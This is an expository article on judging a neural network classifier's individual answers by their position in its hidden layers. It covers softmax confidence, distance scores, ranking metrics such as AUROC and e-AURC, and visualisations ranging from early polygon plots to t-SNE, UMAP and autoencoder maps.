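# Judging the reliability of a neural network's classification from its hidden layers

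## What it means to judge a single classification from a hidden layer

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer gives the class. Engineers adjust the weights in the layers until the network classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly, then count its correct answers on a separate test set. That count is useful for comparing two networks, but much less useful for deciding whether to believe the answer for one photograph. One proposal is to look at the numbers from the hidden layers, which are the layers before the last. If a new photograph produces numbers similar to those from training photographs of the class the network chose, the answer deserves more trust.

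### From an image to a probability

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to serve as an example. It is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and it classifies pictures as airplane, cat or truck. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

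Every internal layer turns that list into another one, a vector of activations, and this vector is the input's *hidden representation* at that layer. The last hidden layer is the *penultimate layer*. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR pictures its vector, written $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$, has 512 entries. From there one linear step produces the class scores, or logits:

$$z = W\phi(x) + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. Each class score is therefore a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant. A function called *softmax* then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

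$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the scores are 1 for airplane, 4 for cat and 0 for truck. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017. Cat has the highest probability, so the network classifies the input as a cat. That probability, 0.936, is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the usual measure of the network's confidence.

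Suppose this network classifies 90 percent of its test pictures correctly. That figure is an average. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines, for each input, the probability that the network's answer is right given that input, and accuracy is the mean of this probability over all inputs. A network could reach 90 percent by having a nine-in-ten chance on every picture, or by being right on every sharp picture and wrong on every blurred one, if one picture in ten is blurred. The owner of a blurred picture cannot tell from the average which of these networks produced the answer, and the average is even less informative about pictures from a source that the test set did not include.

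Unlike accuracy, MSP varies from one input to the next, but it reduces the whole hidden representation to a single number and can lose much of the information in it. Because the class scores are linear, doubling $\phi(x)$ doubles the gaps between them (leaving the constants $b$ aside). The scores in the example become 2, 8 and 0, and MSP rises from 0.936 to 0.997, even though the doubled vector may lie far from that of any cat in the training data. More generally, Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that at any position in the penultimate layer there is one direction in which MSP changes fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves MSP unchanged to a first approximation. In ViT-B/16, an image network of the transformer type whose penultimate layer has 768 entries, 767 of the 768 dimensions are at right angles to that direction. Shin and Kim treat the variation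 that MSP misses as necessary but not sufficient for a hidden layer to add to MSP, since most of that variation may have nothing to do with errors.

### Position among the training examples

To judge a classification from the hidden layer, an engineer stores the hidden representations of the training pictures as a *reference set*, computes the new picture's vector, and checks which stored vectors are close to it. In a well-trained network, the stored vectors form clusters, roughly one per class. Suppose the network calls a new picture a cat. If its vector is deep inside the cat cluster, the picture resembles many for which "cat" was the right answer. If the vector is between the cat and truck clusters, a slightly different picture could have been classified as a truck. If it is far from every cluster, the weights in $W$ are being applied to a kind of vector that did not occur in training.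 The answer has less support in the last two cases. A *distance score* is a number that measures how near or far the new vector is from the stored ones.

The underlying idea predates deep networks. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation* (1994) addressed an industrial problem, which was that nobody could show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified input data that differ significantly from the training data as an important potential source of errors, and investigated how the degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the outputs. He applied this to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. A related chapter, *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), describes the task as non-invasive measurement on pipes that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas, where it is hard to build a model from physical first principles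 and labelled data are needed instead. Bishop measured novelty by the density of the training inputs around the new one. He did not use hidden layers, so his paper is a precedent for linking novelty to reliability but provides no evidence about hidden representations.

Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. Shifting a picture of a truck two pixels to the left changes a large share of its 3,072 numbers, though the truck is the same. A trained network discards much of this variation before the penultimate layer, which makes distances there more meaningful. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, credit Mandelbaum and Weinshall with the first non-Bayesian confidence score to use the activations of a layer other than the last. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's 2017 method used a new input's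 nearest neighbours among those activations.

A network may also discard information needed to judge its answers. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in the hidden layer. A dog picture whose vector falls among the cat vectors is classified as "cat" and gets a good distance score. A better distance formula would not help, because the vector no longer contains the difference between the two animals.

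Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden representations of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how well any method could tell them apart. On the harder collections, even this classifier failed to separate them cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which may be a little strong, since a linear classifier only approximates the best possible score. Still, the classifier was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which a score in ordinary use doesn't have.

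### Wrong, unfamiliar or miscalibrated

The dogs were both unfamiliar and misclassified, two properties that are easy to confuse. Researchers studying classifier confidence have pursued three separate goals, often with the same justification. *Failure prediction* means ranking a classifier's answers so that wrong ones receive lower trust than right ones. *Out-of-distribution detection* means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, for example from a class that the network was never trained on. *Calibration* means matching the stated probabilities to how often the answers are correct, so that of all answers with a stated confidence of 0.8, 80 percent are correct.

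Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use an imaginary classifier of apes and bears to illustrate the difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting classification failures. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed that was absent from the training data, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should raise an alarm, but a failure predictor should not. If it labels an everyday picture of a bear as an ape, only the failure predictor should raise an alarm. Both should raise one for a picture of a house number, because neither available answer can be correct. Jaeger and colleagues complain that most research on out-of-distribution detection names the detection of classifier failures as its main purpose but tests methods only on whether they spot a change of data source. Such a test rewards a method for accepting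 the misclassified bear.

People also confuse uncertainty with unfamiliarity. A network can be undecided between two classes when it sees a blurred picture from the usual source, while a network that knows only cats and dogs may classify an airplane confidently. Li and colleagues therefore object to using either distance or MSP to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their objection applies only partly to failure prediction. The undecided answer about the blurred picture is more likely to be wrong, so a failure predictor should give it a low score.

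Confidence can be well calibrated without ranking correct answers above errors, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. A classifier with 80 percent accuracy that reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Halving every confidence value ruins the calibration but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states that rescaling the scores without changing their order also preserves the set of accepted inputs at any given level of abstention. Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, divides all class scores by a constant before the softmax step. With three or more classes it can occasionally swap two inputs, since MSP depends on all the scores and not just the top one, but Rabanser and Papernot found that calibration of this kind does little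 for the ranking. They conclude that improving the ranking requires information that reorders the answers, and they name richer use of the hidden features as one source.

### Measuring how well a score ranks the answers

A failure predictor gives each answer a trust score, and the user accepts the answers whose score reaches some threshold. To judge the predictor without fixing a threshold, researchers most often use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For failure prediction, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

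Suppose a classifier gives five answers. The three correct ones have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two errors have 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an error. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 with 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Papers on unfamiliar inputs use AUROC for a different comparison. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing, for a distance score on their dog pictures. Each pair they compare consists of a dog picture and a picture from one of the trained classes, whether or not the network classified the second picture correctly.

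Ties count as half a pair, and they are surprisingly common because computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank them. For a transformer classifier on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.95 for MSP when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers and 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers. A distance score could therefore seem to beat MSP only because of rounding.

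AUROC does not show how many errors get through when the user accepts a given share of the answers. The *risk-coverage curve* does. *Coverage* is the share of answers that the user accepts, starting from the highest trust score, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. For the five answers above the curve runs as follows:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk under a perfect ranking |
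|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The mean of the selective risks is the area under the curve, or AURC, which is 0.197 in this example. Even a perfect ranking of the same answers would have an AURC of 0.130, because accepting every answer means accepting both errors. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder the excess AURC, or *e-AURC*. Here it is 0.067, and the best possible value is zero.

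Their example is a network for CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in a hundred classes, that misclassified about 29 percent of 10,000 pictures. When its answers were ranked by MSP, only about 6 percent of the more confident half were wrong, but a perfect ranking would have produced no errors up to a coverage of 71 percent. A real score may be unable to close that gap because, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, some pictures are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier gets them wrong, and no measurement of a hidden layer can predict how an ambiguous picture was labelled.

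Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise e-AURC on other grounds. It still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although the subtraction was supposed to remove that dependence, and it puts excessive weight on errors with high trust scores. Five answers, ranked from most to least trusted, are enough to show the second effect. The rankings "error, correct, correct, correct, error" and "correct, error, correct, error, correct" both have an AUROC of 0.5, since each puts half of the six pairs of a correct answer and an error in the right order. But the first has an e-AURC of 0.37 and the second 0.22, because a single error at the very top raises the selective risk at every low level of coverage. Some users will want that penalty, for instance if they plan to accept only the most trusted answers.

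Traub and colleagues propose instead to divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, accepted or not, and to average the result over the thresholds. Their measure, the AUGRC, treats the two rankings above as equally good. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, using the AUGRC substantially changed the order of the scores on five of six data sets, so which score ranks best can depend on the measure.

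AUROC can mislead when a method alters the classifier, because it does not account for how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues re-examined ConfidNet, which trains an additional component to estimate whether an answer is right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a rival method that averages the softmax output over many randomly thinned copies of the network. But the rival's network made fewer errors, and the rival did better by AURC. Computing a distance score from a finished network does not change the network's answers or errors, so this problem does not arise. Comparisons between networks are harder. In 2026, Shin and Kim still chose e-AURC as their main measure, with AUGRC and AUROC beside it, because they hold that it allows comparison between networks of different accuracy, which Traub and colleagues deny.

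## Inspecting small networks with scatterplots of their activity

AUROC and e-AURC measure the quality of numerical scores. In the early 2000s, some researchers looked for signs of reliability in scatterplots instead. Their networks had at most a few dozen hidden units and their data sets at most a few thousand examples, so one plot could hold a dot for every training example. A person could then see where the dot for a new example fell among the others.

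*Coloring black boxes* (Duch, 2018), presented at a conference in 2003 and posted online in 2018, describes a plot of this kind. Duch objected that accuracy, being an average, treats ten errors with an output near 1 for the wrong class the same as ten errors where the wrong class barely won. He proposed judging a new classification by the position of its dot relative to the training dots. The method is a forerunner of hidden-layer inspection, but its results are evidence only about outputs, because the dots represent the network's class outputs rather than its hidden representations.

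### Placing class outputs on a polygon

A network for $K$ classes gives $K$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_K$, each between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, the outputs of the networks that Duch plotted need not add up to 1. With two classes, he could plot each example as a point $(o_1, o_2)$ in a square. Clear cases lie near the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). An example near (0, 0) activates neither output, and one near (1, 1) comes from a region where the two classes overlap.

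Three or more outputs don't fit on a flat page, so Duch drew a regular polygon with one corner for each class. Call the corner of class $j$ $v_j$ and the centre $S$. He required a linear map that sends an output of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest to that class's corner, and an output of 1 for every class to the centre. Only one map does this:

$$x = S + \sum_{j=1}^{K} o_j\,(v_j - S)$$

The dot starts at the centre and moves towards each corner in proportion to that class's output. For three classes, the polygon is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) and its centre at (0.5, 0.289). Suppose the outputs are (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Equal moves towards all three corners cancel out, so the 0.1 that the outputs have in common has no effect. The dot therefore moves 0.8 of the way from the centre to the first corner and lands at about (0.10, 0.06).

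Outputs of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) both put the dot at the centre, because equal values cancel. The first example resembles no class and the second resembles all of them, a difference that is clear from the three numbers but lost in the plot. Duch pointed out that every output of the form $(a, a, a)$ lands on the centre, and conceded that the detail visible in the two-class square is hard to keep when there are more classes.

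Softmax outputs are unambiguous in a triangle. They add up to 1, so the position of the dot fixes all three probabilities, and a dot at the centre means one third for each class. With more than three classes, different outputs can again land at the same point. In a pentagon, an example with probability 0.5 for each of the two classes on either side of a corner lands at the same point as an example with about 0.45 for the class at that corner and about 0.14 for each of the other four. The dot is nearest to that corner in both cases, even though the corner's class has probability zero in the first.

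### Wine and satellite data

Duch tried the method on 178 wines from one region of Italy. The wines came from three grape varieties, and a chemical analysis measured 13 quantities in each wine. Most of his networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Two hidden units are enough to separate the three varieties perfectly.

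Duch trained a network with three hidden units 20 times from different random starting weights. After ten rounds of training, the best run made 5 errors and the worst made 71. In the plot of the worst run, one wine variety was well separated, but the dots of the other two lay near the centre, which showed where training had stalled. After 30 rounds, two networks made no errors on the training data, and their dots sat almost exactly on the corners. One of them still did significantly worse than the other on test data, because it misclassified several new wines that lay close to isolated training examples. He gives no error counts for the test data. The result shows that training accuracy isn't enough to choose between two networks, but it doesn't show that a viewer could have picked the better one from the plots.

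He also added random noise to the wines and plotted the noisy copies. When he trained a network without any limit on its weights, the original wines collapsed onto the three corners, but with 5 percent noise some copies fell on the lines between the corners and the centre. No output was large in the parts of the input space where those copies lay. He then used regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. A weak penalty of 0.05 partly removed this effect, although the original dots remained very close to the corners. With penalties of 1 and 5 the dots spread out around the corners, showing that some wines of one variety resemble those of another. Even at 5, nearly all the noisy copies stayed around the correct corner.

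Adding noise also revealed differences between networks that the usual statistics missed. Duch compared two networks that each made a single error on the training data. Copies with 2 percent noise showed that one network was more likely to confuse the first pair of varieties, and the other a different pair. If one kind of confusion is more harmful, this difference is a good reason to prefer the network less likely to make it.

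Duch's second kind of network, a radial basis function (RBF) network, has hidden units that respond according to how close the input is to a stored centre. It behaved predictably under strong noise (15 percent). A perceptron with the same number of hidden units and light regularisation made fewer errors, but it placed many noisy copies near the wrong corners, so its wrong answers had high confidence. Duch's explanation is that the perceptron's dots show only how close an example is to a boundary between classes, while the RBF network's dots also reflect how similar examples are to each other. A plot of the perceptron's outputs would therefore place an input that is far from every boundary on a corner, even if the input is also far from every training example.

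The satellite study was closer to a test of individual classifications. Each example has 36 inputs, which describe a patch of three by three pixels in four spectral bands. The classes are types of ground, and *Statlog (Landsat Satellite)* (Srinivasan, 1993) lists grey soil, damp grey soil and very damp grey soil among them. Duch kept five classes to make the figures easier to read, with 3,397 training examples. He writes that he left out mixed soil, but the data contain no examples of it, and his count matches the data without very damp grey soil. Leaving out that class probably made the task easier, since very damp grey soil could easily be confused with damp grey soil.

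He trained a perceptron with 30 hidden units, chose one example from each class, and made 100 noisy copies of each example. For three of the five examples, all 100 copies stayed in the right cluster. For the other two, many copies landed in the centre of the pentagon, where no output is strong. Others lay on the line between the centre and a wrong corner. Some fell in the middle of a wrong cluster, so a small disturbance was enough to turn a correct answer into a confident error.

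The output for the original example doesn't show this, and its dot can look as safe as its neighbours. Researchers later applied the idea to deep networks and measured how far the hidden representation moves. The test has two limits that more copies would not remove. It covers only one example per class, so the three stable clouds don't show whether other examples of those classes are stable. A stable classification can also be wrong, because an example deep inside the wrong class's region keeps its wrong label under noise.

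The plots also give no error rate for a position. A user who sees a new dot halfway between the centre and a corner can tell that few training examples fall there, but not whether 5 or 50 percent of such classifications are wrong. To find out, Duch would have had to set aside labelled examples, divide the polygon into zones and count the errors in each zone. Without those counts, each viewer has to decide how close to a corner is close enough, and two viewers may well disagree. Overlapping dots can also hide a single misclassified example. When a network maps all 178 training wines onto the corners, only three dots are visible.

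### From the outputs to the hidden units

The following year, Duch (2004) applied the same approach to hidden units in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*. The first of the work's two companion papers introduces a projection onto a lattice whose nodes are the corners of a hypercube. The hypercube comes from the range of the activations. If each hidden unit has a value between 0 and 1, every example lies in a square for two units, a cube for three, and an $n$-dimensional cube with $2^n$ corners for $n$ units.

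The second paper plots the hidden activity of RBF networks to draw conclusions about their design and training. Duch found that, depending on a network's parameters, its hidden representations can reach only some parts of the cube, which he calls admissible spaces. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each with the value $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance of the input from the unit's centre and $\sigma$ is the unit's width, and the two centres are $2\sigma$ apart. An input on the first centre has the hidden representation (1, 0.14), and an input halfway between the centres has (0.61, 0.61). No input can reach (1, 1), since it would have to lie on both centres. An area in a plot of hidden units can therefore be empty because no input can reach it, or because no training example fell there, in which case an unfamiliar new input still could.

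Duch illustrated these plots with parity problems, in which the class depends on whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. In *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning*, Duch (2018) worked through the smallest case, a noisy version of the two-bit problem known as XOR. The data form four clusters at the corners of a square, and clusters at opposite corners belong to the same class. His RBF network had two hidden units and a linear output. Training placed the first unit on a corner cluster and the second near the middle of the square. The two clusters at adjacent corners are equally far from the first unit, so they merged in the hidden layer. The hidden representations formed three clean clusters, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides.

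A linear output can divide this arrangement with only one straight boundary, so part of one class always ends up on the wrong side. In cross-validation, where each test example is kept out of training, the network's output was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When Duch instead gave each test example the class of its nearest neighbour in the hidden layer, all the answers were right. In this case, a user who trusted the network only when it agreed with the nearest neighbour would have caught every error.

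This is the clearest evidence in the early work that a hidden layer can hold information about reliability that the output has lost, but it comes from a network that had failed at its task. If a network classifies most examples correctly, its last linear step already separates most of the clusters, so fewer errors of this type remain to be found. Duch says that difficult problems frequently produce clean clusters that a linear output cannot separate. He calls a two-class data set *k-separable* if the examples, projected onto some straight line, fall into $k$ intervals that each contain only one class. XOR needs three intervals, and parity with $n$ bits can be solved with $n+1$.

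Duch examined every way of assigning two classes to the 16 possible strings of four bits to see how common such problems are. A single cut can separate the classes in only 1,880 of these 65,536 assignments, or less than 3 percent. Many of the assignments have no regularity, so this figure is a poor guide to photographs or medical records.

Parity also shows that closeness to training examples can be misleading. In *Towards comprehensive foundations of computational intelligence*, Duch discusses support vector machines, which classify new inputs by comparing them with stored training examples. With a suitable comparison function, such a machine learns a parity problem perfectly, but if one string is left out of training and used as the test, the answer is always wrong. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so the nearest neighbours of 000, which are 001, 010 and 100, all belong to the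 other class. Because these neighbours are close and share a class, a trust score based on distances between raw inputs would be high even though accuracy is 0 percent. Closeness only helps if the hidden layer has first grouped examples of the same class together, as it did for XOR.

### Counting errors by region in a back-pain network

The year before Duch's conference paper, Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues (2002) counted errors by position in a hidden layer in *A Data Visualization Method for Investigating the Reliability of a High-Dimensional Low-back-pain*. They examined a perceptron that sorts patients into three diagnoses: simple low-back pain, nerve root pain and abnormal illness behaviour. The network has five hidden units and 48 yes-or-no inputs, ranging from symptoms to physical examination results. It correctly classified 99 percent of 97 training patients and 77 percent of 99 test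 patients.

Each hidden unit divides the 48-dimensional input space in two with a flat boundary. Vaughn and colleagues labeled the side where the unit's activation is at least 0.5 with a 1 and the other side with a 0. Each patient received a five-bit code, such as 00110, and patients with the same code lie in the same *decision region*. Vaughn and colleagues call the regions that contained correctly classified training patients the network's knowledge bounds. If a new patient fell outside these bounds, the software would warn the surgeon that the diagnosis might be unreliable.

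Of the 32 possible codes, 11 were within the bounds. When Vaughn and colleagues arranged the regions so that neighbours differed by only one or a few bits, regions with the same diagnosis formed continuous chains. Where chains for different diagnoses met, the outputs were often mixed. The only misclassified training patient was at one of these meeting points, between a region for nerve root pain and a region for abnormal illness behaviour.

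Three test patients fell outside the bounds, each in a different region between familiar ones. The network diagnosed two of them correctly, and Vaughn and colleagues concluded that it is partly reliable in such regions. Three patients are too few to support much of a conclusion, because with two successes in three attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 99 percent.

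The regions with training patients are more informative. The published counts for individual regions add up as follows:

| Regions | Training patients | Test patients | Correct test diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most populated region of each diagnosis (3) | 68 | 62 | 51 (82%) |
| Other regions within the bounds (8) | 28 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| The region with only a misclassified training patient (1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
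| Regions with no training patient (3) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The network did better in regions with many training patients, as Vaughn and colleagues also observed. The warning was of little use by comparison, since it would have flagged only one of the 23 misdiagnosed test patients. The other 22 were in regions that also contained training patients.

One reason may be that the codes are very coarse. Forty-eight yes-or-no inputs allow about 280 trillion different patients, and five bits sort them into at most 32 groups, so two patients with the same code can be very different. The codes also omit the size of each activation. A patient with an activation of 0.49 is treated the same as one with 0.01, although the first is almost at the boundary. Vaughn and colleagues note that the activations show how close a patient is to each boundary, but they did not test whether patients near a boundary were misdiagnosed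 more often.

The counts allow a rough comparison with later scores. If the number of training patients in a test patient's region is used as the trust score, the AUROC over the 99 test patients is about 0.60. This is somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but with only 23 errors, the difference could be due to chance.

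## Two-dimensional maps of deep networks' hidden layers

Vaughn and colleagues could list every region of a layer with five hidden units. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so visualizing it requires a *projection*, a method that turns each hidden representation into a point on a plane. Every projection loses information, but the common ones differ in what they lose and in whether they can add a point to a finished map. Judging a single classification requires adding a point, because the input arrives after the researcher has drawn the map.

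### Four ways to flatten a hidden layer

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses straight directions. It subtracts the average hidden representation $\mu$ from every vector in the reference set. It then finds the direction $u_1$ along which the vectors spread out most, and the direction $u_2$ at right angles to it that has the most remaining spread. An input with hidden representation $h$ goes to the point

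$$y = \big(u_1\cdot(h-\mu),\; u_2\cdot(h-\mu)\big)$$

A new input is placed on the map with the same formula, and the other dots don't move. Two dots are never farther apart on the map than their vectors are in the hidden layer, so a gap between two clusters on the map also exists in the hidden layer, but clusters that overlap on the map may be separate there. If ten class clusters are all equally far from one another, any two directions capture at most two ninths of the spread among their centres. An unfamiliar input that is far from a cluster in a direction the map doesn't show can still land in the middle of that cluster on the map.

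*t-SNE*, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep neighbours together. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, set out its steps. The method measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between every two hidden representations and converts the distances from input $i$ into shares:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

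If an input has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the width $\sigma_i$ is 1, their shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The user chooses a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours that should count (about 1.7 in this example), and t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each input until the shares have that perplexity. The similarity of two inputs is the average of their shares in both directions, divided by the number of inputs. On the plane, the similarity of two dots is $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, divided by the total over all pairs. Starting from a rough layout, t-SNE moves the dots step by step to match the similarities on the plane to those in the hidden layer as closely as possible.

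t-SNE produces a list of positions, with no rule for placing new inputs. To add one, a researcher can rerun t-SNE on everything, or keep the existing points fixed and search for the best position for the new one. Liu and colleagues tested the second option by adding a point, rerunning t-SNE from the old layout and measuring how much the old points moved. With 5,000 points, the overall change was 3 to 4 percent, so keeping the old points fixed is a fair approximation. Rerunning t-SNE from a new random start, however, can move whole clusters.

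*UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each input to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, most strongly to the closest. It then pulls linked dots together on the plane and pushes each dot away from randomly chosen others. Like t-SNE, it mainly preserves neighbourhoods. UMAP can place new inputs on a finished map, while standard t-SNE typically has to be rerun. *InfoCIR* (2026), a paper on image search, gives this as a reason for choosing UMAP.

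Both methods rescale the distances around each input, which discards information that is important for judging reliability. If the three neighbours in the example were at distances 10, 20 and 30, t-SNE would set the width to 10 and give them the same shares as before. An input far from the whole reference set therefore still has a full set of neighbours pulling on its dot. Its distance from the training data, which a distance score would measure, barely affects where the dot goes.

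An *autoencoder* is a second neural network with two halves. The first, the encoder, compresses a hidden representation to two numbers, and the second produces an approximation of the original vector from them. Training reduces the difference between the original vector and the approximation. The two numbers are the coordinates on the map, so mapping a new input only requires passing its hidden representation through the encoder. They preserve the information most useful for rebuilding the vector, but distances on the map need not match distances in the hidden layer.

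### Class separation and accuracy

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), used t-SNE to examine how the separation of classes on a map relates to a network's performance. They trained two networks on each of three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. One was a perceptron with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. The other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with 512 units in its last hidden layer. Each map showed 2,000 images as dots. They scored each map by its *neighbourhood hit*, the share of a dot's six nearest dots that belong to the same class as it, averaged over all dots.

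On MNIST, the raw pixels already gave a neighbourhood hit of 89 percent. The perceptron's last hidden layer gave 84 percent before training, when its weights were random, and 98 percent afterwards. The house numbers were harder, and training raised the figure for the last hidden layer from 21 to 67 percent. The first hidden layer reached only 53 percent after training, so the later layers had added to the separation. A map can look well organised even when the network classifies poorly, as it did for the untrained MNIST network, whose answers would have been no better than guesses.

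Among trained networks, separation and accuracy mostly rose together:

| Images | Network | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test | Perceptron | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, training | Convolutional | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN, test | Convolutional | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| SVHN, training | Perceptron | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| SVHN, test | Perceptron | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, test | Convolutional | 53.4% | 78.7% |

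The accuracies for the SVHN test images come from the whole test set, and the others come from only the images on the map. The CIFAR-10 network has by far the worst separation, yet it is slightly more accurate on test images than the SVHN perceptron. Rauber and colleagues warn that poor separation on a map does not necessarily mean the task is difficult.

They also marked the misclassified images. On the CIFAR-10 map and the map of the perceptron's training images, most errors lay in a central area where the classes overlapped, which they call a confusion zone. Dots surrounded by another class were often errors too. For example, one 3 lay beside the cluster of 5s, and the network classified it as a 5. But Rauber and colleagues give no count of errors inside and outside the zones, and they did not check whether MSP was already low for the same images. It probably was for many of them, because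 the class scores are computed directly from the layer shown on the map.

The 3 among the 5s stands out because Rauber and colleagues coloured each dot by its true class, which a user does not know for a new input. Without that colour, the user sees an image that the network classifies as a 5, next to many other 5s, and has no reason to suspect an error. An image can also be in an odd position and still be classified correctly. Two training images of a 7 lay near the cluster of 1s, and the network classified both correctly, though Rauber and colleagues suspect that it had memorised them.

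The maps were more convincing as a way to find problems in a whole data set. Each digit class in SVHN formed two clusters, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background. Rauber and colleagues removed this difference by filtering the images so that only the edges of the digits stood out, then retrained the networks. Accuracy on test images rose by 4 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network, which confirmed the hypothesis suggested by the map.

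Researchers still use such maps for inspection. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies UMAP to the penultimate layer of a network that separates real astronomical detections from spurious ones. Its interactive map shows the type of error, the predicted probability and the model's uncertainty for each dot. The paper reasonably describes the map as a qualitative tool for examining misclassifications and possible label errors.

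### An autoencoder map with an error estimate

Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, wanted a map that could respond to new inputs immediately. Their method joins the activations of all hidden layers into one vector and compresses it with a variational autoencoder, which also pushes the map positions towards a standard normal distribution. For MNIST, they used a perceptron with 12 hidden layers of 200 units, so the autoencoder compressed 2,400 activations to two numbers. For CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional network but encoded only its three fully connected layers, which have 1,536 activations in all. The classifiers' test accuracies were 96.6 percent on MNIST and 76.2 percent on CIFAR-10.

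On both maps the classes formed clusters, and misclassified images tended to lie at the borders between them. One handwritten 4 that the network classified as a 2 produced weak activations and lay between the clusters for those digits. Another image, a 6 that the network classified as a 4, strongly activated units associated with both digits and lay halfway between their clusters.

Pardo and colleagues then trained a small third network to estimate the classifier's error from the two map coordinates. This gives every position on the map an error estimate, which Duch's plots lacked. The estimate is the expected squared difference between the classifier's outputs and the right answer, on a logarithmic scale, so it is not the probability that the classification is wrong. Because the third network learned from errors on the training images, its estimates are too optimistic if the classifier does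 much worse on new images.

On the MNIST test images, the estimated error was on average 100 to 1,000 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. Many cats were in the dog cluster and many dogs were among the cats, and the estimator gave some of these misclassified images the low values typical of correct answers. Any score based on position misses wrong answers of this kind, where the image looks typical of the wrong class.

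Pardo and colleagues also do not compare their estimates with MSP or any other measure based on the classifier's outputs. They show how the estimates are distributed for right and wrong answers, but do not report an AUROC. A map position computed from all hidden layers could contain more information than the outputs do, or less, because 2,400 numbers are reduced to two.

They also tracked how the dots moved as the input changed. As they added more noise to 200 copies of a handwritten 1, the copies' dots drifted away from the original's, and the network started to classify some copies as 2s and 4s. A network trained on noisy images was much more stable. In another test, they altered CIFAR-10 images in up to 100 small steps designed to produce a particular wrong answer. The dots crossed areas of high estimated error on the way to the target class. But a user normally receives only the final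 image, and after a successful attack its dot is already in the wrong cluster.

### Comparing maps of different layers

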